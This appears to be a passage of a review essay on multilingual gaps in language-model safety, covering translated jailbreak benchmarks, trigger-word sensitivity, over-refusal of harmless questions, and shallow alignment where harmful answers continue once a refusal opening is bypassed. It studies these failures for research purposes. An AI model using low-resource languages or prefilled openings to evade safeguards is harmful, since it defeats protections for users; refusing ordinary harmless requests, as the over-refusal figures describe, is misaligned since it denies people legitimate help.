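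The gap has narrowed for commercial models in these ten languages, and for some models it has reversed. The comparison with 2023 isn't exact, since the judge and the sampling differ. Most of the models tested were the smaller, cheaper ones in their families, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the result may not hold for flagship models.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok looked safer in low-resource languages only because it didn't understand the requests. A judge model found signs of incomprehension in 2.2% of Grok's answers, and correcting for them changed the rates by less than a percentage point, so incomprehension doesn't explain the difference. Grok might still be more cautious about everything in Bengali, and testing that would require harmless Bengali requests.

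Averages can also hide gaps for particular requests. To look for them, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing that treats each model as a student and each request as an exam question:

P(safe answer) = sigmoid(α · [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is the model's general safety, and δ is how much that changes in a given language. On the other side, β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language for all models, and τ is the extra difficulty of this particular request in this language. The factor α is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. τ was larger than the language's overall effect for 44% of the requests in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages. Requests about theft and weapons stood out, but those about discrimination didn't. A model with a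 respectable average in Javanese can therefore still be much weaker on particular topics than it is in English.

Results for smaller languages look much worse. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Zhang and colleagues also tested, in English and four West African languages. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about two million speakers.

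This is weak evidence for a large gap, for several reasons. There were only 14 requests per language. With so few, a rate of 35% has a confidence interval from about 16% to 61%, so the order of the four languages could easily be chance. The English requests were blunt, while the others carried the same intent inside stories, role play or folklore research. Faruna reports that such framing made the model comply more often in English too, but argues that language was still the main factor. The labelling is a more basic problem. A program searched each answer for English phrases such as "I can't" and "apologize", and it also treated any answer under 20 words as a likely refusal. If Gemini declined politely in Yoruba and took 30 words over it, the program would have recorded compliance. Faruna acknowledges this. (The paper's summary score is also off. Its formula, 1 minus the ratio of the two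 refusal rates, gives 0.61 for Igala, but the published 0.55 is the plain difference between 90% and 35%.)

Developers report steady overall improvement. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports consistently harmless answers to single harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in both respects. Overall figures can improve while results get worse in a language with few test requests, so they are little help in judging whether the gap between languages has closed for the newest models.

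### The joint government test

People settled the labels in the test by government institutes, so it is a useful check on the other results. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the test, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. The full English set had 699 requests on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override the model's instructions.

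Vij and colleagues report the share of answers that were "acceptable", meaning safe and relevant. This isn't a refusal rate, since some requests were harmless and a safe answer could also count as acceptable. The two models averaged 85.1% and 73.7%, but the results don't show which average belongs to which model. Other languages mostly scored slightly below English, and all were within roughly 10 to 15 points of it. Mandarin and Japanese scored below English, as did Kiswahili. On privacy, English scored below other languages, trailing the best language by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

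The results also varied a lot within a language. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points on the same category. The institutes tested Cantonese only on privacy and intellectual property, and about as many requests went wrong only in English as only in Cantonese. A small difference between two languages' averages can therefore hide many requests that go wrong in one language but not the other.

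Both models date from 2024, so the exercise can't tell us whether the gap has narrowed in the newest ones. Still, it shows that a careful test with human labels can find a much smaller gap than the Yoruba and Somali figures suggest, at least for larger models and more widely spoken languages.

### Errors in the measurements

Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ, although translation errors probably explain some of the most extreme results for single requests. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 of the MultiJail requests in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The dataset's makers had described it as natively translated, but 40 of the translations were rated poor or unintelligible and 66 more had noticeable problems. One translation changed hot-wiring a car to warming it up.

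Other results suggest that translation matters more than that. When Ifebi and colleagues tested a second machine-translated version of their requests, Llama's rate in Hindi rose from 15% to 48%. In *HealMed*, medical experts rated the machine translations above 4.7 out of 5 on average. Yet when the experts corrected them, models' accuracy on closed questions in Zulu moved by an average of 5.8 points, sometimes up and sometimes down. A translation can evidently satisfy an expert and still change how a model responds. A gap of a few points between two languages is therefore too small to interpret without checking the effect of translation.

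Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the 315 original English requests, and it classed 45 as harmless or mostly harmless, including one about how to stop criminals from using the user's credit card. The usual scoring counts a refusal of that request as safe.

Judge models add further errors. In the joint government test, the judge model and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and no more than 5% in the other four languages. These errors are as large as the differences between languages that the test was meant to measure. They also don't track the amount of text available in each language, since Japanese has plenty of text and the highest disagreement rate. The most common error was accepting an answer that began with a warning and then helped anyway, so the judge's labels made models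 look safer than they were.

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) found a similar weakness in judgments of general answer quality. It compared 90,000 human evaluations with 30,000 by language models in ten Indian languages. People and models agreed fairly well on which of two answers was better, but less well when they scored single answers, especially in Bengali and Odia. Labelling an answer as harmful also means judging a single answer.

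Researchers check their judges, but usually on small samples. In the MultiJail analysis, two authors labelled 300 answers, 30 per language, and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% and 97% of them. For seven of the ten languages, the check involved no native speakers and relied on Google Translate where needed. Switching to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge raised GPT-4o mini's harmful-answer rate from 6.6% to 9.7%, a change about as large as many of the gaps between languages. In the Somali test, the judge's own safety measures stopped it from labelling 34 of 800 answers, so Dahir labelled those by hand. Dahir also checked a sample of 74 others and agreed with the judge on all of them, but attributes this to the answers being so easy to tell apart.

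The style of a refusal also differs between languages. Annotators in the joint test noticed that models avoided blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where they would seem rude. In Cantonese, some answers steered the user towards something legal without ever saying no. Labelling refusals by matching phrases will miss many of these indirect refusals, even if the list is translated.

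One answer per request may not be enough either. Zhang and colleagues found that models were less consistent in low-resource languages, giving a safe answer on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next. The Somali test and the main analysis in the joint government test both used one answer per request.

Even a perfectly translated test can cover the wrong harms. One request in the joint test concerned copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016, so a model had no reason to refuse. Tests translated from English also miss harms that have no English equivalent, and this error is harder to spot. For this reason, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI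 and Anthropic, argues for writing tests in each language from scratch. It also matters who defines the harms. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), the Kenyan team labelled the Kiswahili answers in the joint test and wrote the analysis, but didn't choose the models or define the measures.

Writing requests natively gives up the main advantage of the standard test, which is that its requests match across languages. Faruna's West African requests sound like something a local user might write, so they don't match the English ones. Translated requests match better but may be unnatural or irrelevant. A researcher could use both kinds, which would at least show how much the gap in refusal rates depends on the choice.

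### Pretraining and safety data

Even a test without any of these errors could not separate the effects of a shortage of pretraining text in a language from those of a shortage of safety data. The statistical model that Zhang and colleagues used has the same limitation. It separates the difficulty of a request from the difficulty of the language, but its γ and δ combine everything that makes the language hard, including both shortages.

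*HealMed* classes Thai as a lower-resource language and Japanese as a higher-resource one, but in Wang and colleagues' table, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 10.0% of the Thai requests and 25.0% of the Japanese ones. For Qwen and Gemma, the compliance rates in the two languages differ by no more than about a point. Meta officially supports eight languages in Llama 3.1, including Thai but not Japanese. The most likely reason for Llama's gap is something Meta did for its supported languages, since the amount of text on the internet can't easily explain it. Supporting a language can mean adding ordinary conversations as well as refusals to the training data, and either might have lowered compliance in Thai.

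Commercial models provide weak evidence in the other direction. The five in *HealMed*'s main comparison, which include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, were only 1.9 to 5.5 points less accurate on closed medical questions in lower-resource languages than in higher-resource ones, while Qwen2.5-72B was 26.8 points less accurate. So the companies whose models show small safety gaps also make models that understand Swahili and Zulu well, as one would expect if poor understanding caused much of the gap. These companies could also afford to write refusals in those languages, which might explain the small gaps instead. But the Frontier Model Forum states, without giving figures, that safety training rarely happens outside English, and then only in a handful of high-resource languages. If that is true of these models, they must have learned to refuse in Swahili and Javanese largely by transfer from English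 or a few other languages, which would be difficult if they had mainly learned to react to English words.

In commercial products, a refusal may not come from the model. Companies often add separate classifiers that screen requests and answers, and these have their own training data and language gaps. The Forum's brief says it is still unclear whether safety drops outside English because of the model, the classifiers or both, and recommends testing the two separately. Outsiders can only count refusals with most commercial models, but with open models they can run these separate tests. They can also examine the models' internals, as Wang and colleagues did and as Aziz, Hanif and Koto did for low-resource languages, or retrain the models with a different language mix.

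## Tests of how far refusal depends on particular words

Translation changes every word of a request, so a drop in refusals can't show whether the model was relying on a few alarming English words. Researchers can test this more directly in English by keeping the alarming words and making the request harmless, or by keeping the request and changing the words. Such tests help predict a language gap, though they don't measure one. If a model hardly reacts to particular English words, removing them through translation should have little effect on its refusals.

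### Harmless questions with alarming words

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless English questions that resemble harmful ones. The ten types include words with two meanings ("kill a Python process"), figures of speech, violence in video games, definitions, historical events and private details of fictional characters. The test also includes 200 harmful counterparts with as few changes as possible, such as replacing the Python process with a person. Without these, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

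Llama 2 70B fully refused 38% of the harmless questions, including 24 of the 25 set in a safe context such as a video game, and partly refused another 21.6%. It also refused essentially all the harmful questions. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of the harmless questions and fully answered just one of the harmful ones. The two sets share most of their wording, so GPT-4 can't have been reacting mainly to the shared words.

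Röttger and colleagues called Llama's problem "lexical overfitting" and offered an early version of the trigger-word explanation. They couldn't check it because Meta had not published the training data. One of their own results also complicates the explanation. The 38% full refusal rate came from Llama 2 with Meta's original system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Without that prompt, the same model fully refused 14%, so the prompt more than doubled the rate with no change to the safety training.

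Some false refusals involved no alarming words. GPT-4 refused 13 of the 25 questions about fictional characters' private details, such as James Bond's social security number. That question resembles a request for a real person's data. Both models are long obsolete, but researchers still use the questions.

### What a model learns from refusals

Researchers can find out what safety training links to refusal by doing the training themselves. Xue and colleagues made their harmless training examples by removing the harmful part of harmful requests, and they also tested how models respond to what was left. In their example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a question about getting documents out of an office filing cabinet legally. They kept a remainder only if GPT-4o would answer it. They call these remainders refusal triggers because they are harmless but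 occur alongside refusals in training.

They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely refused anything. It refused 3.6% of the harmless remainders before the training and 100% after training only on harmful requests paired with refusals. In another run, they mixed in harmless requests with normal answers and gave these 80% of the weight in the training objective. The model still refused 71.4% of the remainders.

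The 100% refusal rate is less informative than it looks, because a model trained only on refusals may refuse everything, including requests that share no wording with the training data. Something similar happened in a related run, where the same model refused 96% of school maths problems even though its training had included general-purpose requests with normal answers. School maths problems aren't alarming, so the model's refusals had spread well beyond any trigger.

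The more useful evidence comes from paraphrases of each remainder, which GPT-4o wrote at three levels. Level 1 paraphrases had to keep every person, thing and action but could use different words. Level 2 paraphrases could drop one of these elements, and Level 3 paraphrases could drop any number. In the filing cabinet example, the Level 3 version is only about safely obtaining documents from an office. The table gives the percentage of requests refused.

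| Harmless request | Before training | Refusals only | Refusals and harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder as extracted | 3.6 | 100.0 | 71.4 |
| Level 1: same content, reworded | 3.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 |
| Level 2: one element may go | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Level 3: any elements may go | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

In the last column, rewording changed the number of refusals by about two out of 248 requests, while dropping content lowered the refusal rate by 26 percentage points. A second experiment with Llama 2 and a different training method gave the same pattern (66.9%, 66.1%, 62.3% and 31.7%). Situations and topics therefore seem to trigger refusals more than particular words do. This counts against the idea that refusals depend on English wording, because a good translation keeps the situation and the topic.

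The test isn't clean, though, because the Level 1 version of the filing cabinet question still contains "filing cabinet", "documents" and "office", and the model could have been reacting to those words. In a stricter test, the two versions would share no content words. A translation into an unrelated language would come close to that, but Xue and colleagues worked only in English.

The paraphrases also affected how well the remedy worked. When Xue and colleagues used the remainders themselves as harmless training examples, the model refused 21% of ordinary conversational requests. It refused 55% with Level 2 versions and 60% with Level 3 versions. Harmless examples evidently have to be very close to the harmful ones to teach the model to tell them apart.

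Refusal depends on the wording of the refusals used in training as well as the wording of the requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned models on 256 safety-related requests and 1,024 ordinary ones, and varied only how the safety answers were written. When these answers opened with a stock apology and then gave an explanation, Llama-3.1-8B fully answered 39% of XSTest's harmless questions. Moving the apology to the end raised this to 60%, and removing it raised it to 71%. The figure was highest, at 80%, when the explanations named the specific harmful action.

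All these versions of the model still refused at least 94% of harmful requests. They were trained on the same requests, but they differed widely in how often alarming words led them to refuse harmless ones. Kim and Kim think a stock phrase encourages the model to rely on superficial cues. If they are right, the problem comes from both the alarming vocabulary of English safety data and its repetitive answers. Developers could make the answers less repetitive without adding any languages, but nobody has shown that this would narrow a language gap.

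### Measuring single words

Xue and colleagues tested whole requests. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang and colleagues changed prompts one word at a time. They tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters and collected ten answers to each prompt.

The first experiment added one alarming but unrelated word to the end of 130 harmful prompts that all eight models had answered at least some of the time. Refusal rose in every model, and the increase ranged from 10 percentage points in the smallest, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to 49 in the largest, Qwen3.5-27B, so this weakness doesn't disappear as models get better at reading. The effect was usually smaller when the word was at the start or in the middle.

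Adding any stray word might make a model more likely to refuse, so Zhang and colleagues also compared alarming words with neutral words of similar length. They added the words to 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. Ten highly alarming words raised refusal by 37 points more than their neutral counterparts did.

In 98.6% of those refusals, the model treated the extra word as part of what the user wanted, so they don't really show that the model ignores meaning. A person might also wonder about an ordinary question with a word for a violent crime added to the end.

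Replacing a word is a fairer test because the request can stay the same. Zhang and colleagues took harmless prompts that the models refused and replaced one ordinary word in each with a less alarming synonym. Refusal fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word in the same prompts changed refusal by at most 2 points.

Because synonyms are rarely exact, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna, which had not written any of the replacements, check whether each edited prompt was still the same request. It accepted only 61% of them, and on those, refusal fell by 2 to 16 points. A second, more lenient judge accepted 79%, and on the prompts that both accepted, refusal again fell by 2 to 16 points. So some of the original effect probably came from changes in meaning, but a real effect of wording remained in most of the models.

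Refusal of harmful prompts also depends on wording. A similar replacement lowered it by 8 to 23 points, but the share of harmful answers rose by at most 4 points. Much as in the Somali test, most of the prompts that were no longer refused didn't get harmful answers.

#### A score for every word

Zhang and colleagues also ranked English words by their effect on refusal. They recorded Qwen3.5-4B's internal activations just before it began to answer, first with an alarming word at the end of the prompt and then with a neutral one. They averaged the difference over 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words to get a scale. They then added each of 71,583 words to the end of 48 prompts and measured how far it moved the model's activations along that scale.

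The scores predicted changes in refusal well. For 40 words added to new prompts, the rank correlation between a word's score and the change was 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match in order. In the other seven models, each with its own table, the correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.96. The tables match only partly, but 60 words are in the top 1% for all eight models.

One result from the same work indicates that the models respond to what the user wants to kill as well as to the word "kill". Many of XSTest's harmless questions and their harmful counterparts contain "kill", and the researchers' method picked it out as the most influential word in both sets. Yet the activations for the two sets were far apart on the scale. In every model, a randomly chosen harmful question scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 94% of the time.

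The table is limited evidence about the effects of English-heavy safety data, for two reasons. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare models before and after safety training, so the sensitivity could have come from pretraining, where alarming words also tend to appear in harmful contexts. They also used only English prompts and words, though they point out that the same method would work for any language a model can read. If "bomb" scored high and its Zulu translation scored near zero in a model that clearly knew both words, that would be good evidence for a shortcut based on English words.

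### Changing the language as well

A few studies combine alarming content with a change of language. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to detoxify hate speech by rewriting abusive messages politely while keeping their point. The task is harmless and useful to moderators. Refusal rates on three English datasets ranged from about 3% to 32%, including partial refusals, where the model did the task but added unrequested moral advice.

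GPT-4o-mini refused 11.78% of the messages in one English dataset. When Im and colleagues machine-translated the same messages into Chinese, had the model detoxify them and translated the results back, it refused 1.09%. Because the messages were the same, differences between datasets can't explain the drop. It looks like what the trigger-word account predicts, with false refusals disappearing along with the English slurs.

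There are at least two other explanations. The translation program may have softened the abuse before GPT-4o-mini received it. Or GPT-4o-mini may be worse at detecting abuse in Chinese, which is how Im and colleagues interpret the low refusal rates they found on Chinese hate speech. The rewritten messages could help to settle this, since a model that doesn't detect an insult will tend to leave it in. But for this experiment they published toxicity scores only for the original messages that the model still refused, so moderators have reason to be careful about treating the drop to 1.09% as an improvement.

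Im and colleagues also looked for the cause of the refusals within English. The messages that models refused were usually more toxic than average, according to an automatic classifier, but many contained no swear words. In the dataset with the most refusals, only about 20% of the refused messages contained any. They conclude that overall toxicity matters more than swearing. This is weak evidence against word triggers, because the share of refused messages with swear words means little without the share among accepted ones. The names of nationalities and religions could also be triggers, since messages about nationality were 1.63 times as common among the refusals as in the data overall, and those about religion 1.49 times.

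The results for other languages don't form a simple pattern. GPT-4o-mini refused only 0.44% of the Chinese messages, but Gemma 2 9B refused over 40% of the Spanish ones, and Spanish had the highest refusal rates across the models. The messages came from a different dataset for each language, so the Spanish ones may have been nastier. Still, models don't need English words to refuse. Olmo also refused 48% of Neuwinger and colleagues' harmless requests in Czech and 45% in Arabic, though only 6.5% in Amharic.

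Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, used matched prompts instead. They gave two models 4,900 unfinished English sentences about social groups, such as "A [group] tends to...", along with machine translations into Swahili. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused to complete 169 of the English sentences and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed everything in both languages. Of the 169 refusals, 104 concerned race or ethnicity. (The paper gives a "refusal rate" of 17.8% for "Black person". With 50 sentence templates, this is almost certainly that phrase's share of the 169 refusals, which would mean that GPT-5.2 refused about 30 of the 50.)

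They say the result is consistent with refusals that depend on English wording, but note that they couldn't observe the mechanism. The result fits that account better than Im and colleagues' comparison of languages does, because the sentences match across the two languages. They also call the English refusals false, which is debatable because a sentence that begins "A [group] tends to" invites a stereotype. GPT-5.2 supplied one in over 40% of cases in both languages. If refusing was reasonable, the missing Swahili refusals could mean that the model failed to detect the problem. The translation program also mangled the names of several groups, so some of the Swahili prompts were faulty.

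#### Translating part of a request

If refusal depends on English words for harmful things, translating those words should affect refusal more than translating the rest of the request. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, tested this with 190 harmful requests. They split each request into an instruction, such as "Write a script", and the harmful content, then wrote each part in English, Chinese or Spanish while leaving the connecting words in English. The last two columns of the table show the refusal rate when only the instruction was in Chinese or Spanish minus the rate when only the harmful content was, in percentage points.

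| Model | Refusal, all English | Difference, Spanish | Difference, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek | 97.4% | 5.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5% | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 88.4% | 13.7 | 2.6 |

Most of the differences are in the direction the trigger-word account predicts, but they are small. Only the 13.7-point difference for Mistral Small 4 in Spanish remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the harmful content is usually longer than the instruction, averaging about 14 characters in Chinese compared with 6 for the instruction. Translating the harmful content therefore replaces more of the English text, whatever the words mean.

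Confusion about the mixed prompts doesn't seem to explain the differences. Gemini could correctly restate both parts of the request in 70% of the prompts, and among requests where it understood both versions, the differences were still 4.6 points in Spanish and 6.0 in Chinese. A test on 50 harmless questions found no clear differences in any model, but that is too few questions to show whether the effect is specific to harmful content.

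Refusal rates varied across the nine combinations of languages but stayed high in all of them. GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of the requests, and Mistral Small 4, the most affected model, always refused at least 73.7%. Some of those combinations contained no English word for anything harmful, so English trigger words can't be the main basis of refusal for these models and two high-resource languages.

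That doesn't rule out word triggers. Developers may have used safety data in Spanish and Chinese, and if so, the models could have learned alarming words in those languages too. The requests also came from public lists that developers have had for years. GPT-5.4-mini's refusal rate is so close to 100% that a moderate sensitivity to words might not show. None of this applies to Zulu or Yoruba, where the gaps in refusal are largest.

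### Separating harm, wording and language

The results seem to disagree. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one word can change refusal rates by tens of points, yet in most of Zhou and colleagues' tests, translating all the harmful content changes them only slightly. The choice of prompts probably explains part of this difference. A word can change the decision only when the model is close to undecided, and Zhang and colleagues used prompts that models sometimes answered, or harmless ones that looked suspicious. Zhou and colleagues used blunt requests that models almost always refuse in English.

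*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compares harmful and harmless English prompts with and without alarming words. One model refused 66% of the harmful prompts that contained such words and 59% of those that didn't, but only 12% of harmless prompts with alarming words. A Qwen model refused every harmful prompt in both groups, so that comparison could not show an effect of wording. In both models, refusal depended far more on whether a prompt was harmful than on whether it contained alarming words.

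In the toy model, removing the alarming words from a request reduces refusals more when the model only partly understands the request. Sensitivity to particular words could therefore contribute to the gap in Zulu even if it hardly matters for blunt English requests.

Testing how far refusal depends on particular words would require varying harm, wording and language independently, and no published experiment seems to do this. The closest is the benchmark by Ifebi and colleagues, which pairs every harmful request with a harmless one and includes a version that translates only the words that differ between the two. But they report refusal rates only for the harmful requests, and they don't separate alarming wording from harmful meaning.

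A full test would need harmful and harmless requests in every language, each written once in alarming words and once in bland words. Machine translation couldn't produce them. "Kill a process" is a useful test in English because "kill" also applies to people, but Zulu may use a different verb for stopping a program. Native speakers would have to find alarming words with innocent uses in their own language.

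If English trigger words cause the gap in refusals between English and Zulu, alarming wording should raise refusals a lot in English and very little in Zulu, while harmful requests in bland words should be refused at about the same rate in both. If the cause is instead that the model understands Zulu poorly, the difference in refusal rates between harmful and harmless requests should be smaller in Zulu, whichever words they use. Running the same prompts on a model before and after English-only safety training would show whether its sensitivity to English words came from that training or from pretraining.

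## How far into the answer safety training reaches

The word-level tests all varied the request, but safety training also shapes the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this training mainly changes the first few tokens, which they called shallow alignment. Refusals did open uniformly in the models they studied. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma 7B chat model opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

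### Measuring the change token by token

To find where training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model, the version that existed after pretraining. They collected a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests and had both models predict every token of it from the request and the tokens before. Write c for everything before position k, π for the chat model's probabilities and π₀ for the base model's. The per-token divergence at that position is

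D(k) = Σ π(v|c) · log [π(v|c) / π₀(v|c)],

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. In words, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the chat model makes each token, then average these logarithms, using the chat model's own probabilities as weights. The result, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose the base model gives "I" a 10% chance of coming next and "Sure" 90%, and the chat model reverses these figures. The divergence is then about 1.76 (using natural logarithms).

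For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat models predicted the rest much as the base models did.

Ordinary safety tests don't reveal this, because the probability of a whole harmful answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest | first token).

Safety training can bring the probability of a harmful answer close to zero just by teaching the model to open with a refusal. Training that does only this leaves the model as likely as before to continue harmfully after any other opening, so safety tends to fail whenever an answer doesn't open with a refusal.

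This comparison can't isolate the effect of safety training, because a chat model differs from its base model in everything the developer did after pretraining, including teaching it to open answers like an assistant. Some of the early divergence may therefore have nothing to do with safety. Measuring the divergence on harmless requests as well gives a baseline. *SAVeR²* (2026) does this for a method that trains models to reason about safety before they answer. It averages D(k) over all examples and finds that the divergence stays high deep into the output on safety data but is very low on general data, so safety training evidently doesn't have to be shallow. However, a high divergence shows only that training changed the model's predictions, and other tests are needed to show whether the change made it safer.

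### What a refusal phrase can do by itself

Qi and colleagues also gave the base models, which had no safety training, the first words of a refusal and let them continue. The table shows some of the resulting rates of harmful answers, in percent, as judged by GPT-4.

| Start of the answer | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing supplied | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
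| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The chat versions scored 0% and 2.1% without any help, so the longest phrase made an untrained model about as safe as a trained one. People who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to comply, and models learn that pattern in pretraining.

The requests in this test were all harmful. Given the same phrase, a base model would presumably also decline to share a cake recipe. So safety training still has to teach a model when to open with a refusal, even if it needs to teach little about what comes next. A model with shallow alignment might decide this from the meaning of the request or from its English wording, and the divergence doesn't show which.

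### Why training settles on the opening

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* that people usually put a refusal at the start of an answer and use the same few phrases for every kind of harmful request. A model can therefore earn a high reward by learning one or two openings. When Gu and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 harmful requests, all of its refusals began with "I", 96% of them with "I cannot fulfill" and the rest with "I apologize".

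Supervised fine-tuning data also lacks answers that start to give harmful instructions and then refuse, because nobody writes them. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalizes only answers that the model writes itself. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what it would write after one.

Preference tuning also favors changing mainly the opening tokens, because it penalizes the model for diverging from a frozen copy of itself. Changing the opening to a refusal incurs some of this penalty. The base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun, so changing the later tokens would increase the penalty without adding much reward. Supervised fine-tuning usually has no such penalty, so the penalty can't be the only reason safety training mostly changes the opening.

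Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, describe a cause that applies to both kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning pushes up the score of each token in an example answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives "I cannot" a 1% chance as an opening, and then gives the next words of the refusal a 99% chance, the push is 0.99 for the opening and 0.01 for the words after it. Lyu and colleagues proved more generally that when the base model predicts the later tokens with probability above 1 − ε, the effect of the model's weights on those predictions at the start of training is at most a constant times √ε.

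Real models assign refusal tokens much lower probabilities than the proof assumes. Lyu and colleagues measured these probabilities in the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful requests with matching refusals. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5. That would still leave about half of the maximum push on later tokens, which make up most of a refusal. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption holds only loosely, and attribute the shortfall to the many equivalent ways of wording a sentence. The proof therefore explains why training favours the opening, but probably not why the concentration is so strong.

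*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues more broadly that early tokens affect every later prediction, so the parts of the model that handle them receive training signals from many positions, while the last tokens contribute only to their own predictions. This would be true of any fine-tuning, even on harmless conversations, so it doesn't explain anything specific to refusals.

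### Teaching models to refuse later

Qi and colleagues created the examples missing from the data. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further to produce the refusals. Half of the time, the refusal came at the start. Otherwise, it followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, which often broke off mid-sentence. They also trained the model on ordinary requests paired with its own earlier answers, to keep its other behavior the same.

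Retraining increased the model's divergence from the base model at later tokens, as intended. Given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued with harmful content in 57.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% for the retrained model. General ability declined slightly, with the win rate against an older model's answers falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Safety training becomes less effective in longer answers. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested models that were 500 tokens into a harmful answer. The ordinary Gemma-2-9B chat model broke off in at most 1.3% of cases on each of four test sets, while a version also trained on refusals that come later in an answer broke off in 47% to 61%. The extra training didn't make the model more cautious in general, since it refused 12.8% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 14.0% before.

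Zhang and colleagues also found that models can detect harm in their own answers without acting on it. Chat models mark the start of every reply with a few special tokens, which safety training has repeatedly paired with the decision to refuse. The researchers inserted these tokens again in the middle of an answer and read the model's activations there. From these activations, a simple classifier could tell harmful answers from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy, much better than when it used the activations at the last ordinary token. Using the classifier to stop harmful answers worked almost every time, even 2,500 tokens in, and blocked very few harmless ones. These models can therefore recognise harm far into an answer, even though their tendency to refuse is shallow.

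Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, accept that the opening determines the rest of the answer, and change what the opening contains. Their model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision such as "COMPLY" or "REFUSE", and only then the reply. In one version of the training, a program checks the decision against what the researchers already know about the conversation, so no judge model is needed. On five sets of conversations that build up to a harmful request, this version raised Llama-3.1-8B's average share of safe answers from 59.9% to 90.4%, and Qwen3-8B's from 46.1% to 93.4%.

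Ma and colleagues compared the model before and after training, using the same instructions. The two versions diverged throughout the assessment, most strongly around the decision, and the difference faded during the reply. Removing the decision line worsened results more than any other change they tried. The method also increased over-refusal. Llama's refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 10.0% to 20.4%, and Qwen's from 7.2% to 26.4%. On a second test of the same kind, both trained models refused more than half of the harmless requests, so the method is hard to recommend in its current form for a general-purpose chatbot.

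### Refusal openings in other languages

Shallow alignment would produce a language gap if training had strengthened only the English refusal openings. Wang and colleagues' lists of refusal openings give some idea of whether it did. They contain the first tokens that were common only in each model's answers to harmful requests. The table shows six of the languages.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
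|---|---|---|---|
| English | I, As | I, It | I |
| German | Es, Ich | Ich | Ich |
| Chinese | 我 | 我, 很 | 我 |
| Japanese | 申し, 私は | 申し訳, 私は | 私は |
| Korean | 죄 | 죄 | 저 |
| Yoruba | Mo | Mi, Emi | I |

Most of these are words for "I" or the beginning of an apology, such as the Japanese 申し訳 and the Korean 죄. All three models have learned to open refusals in German, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and two of them in Yoruba. Llama's Yoruba entry is probably the English "I", although the token could also begin a Yoruba word.

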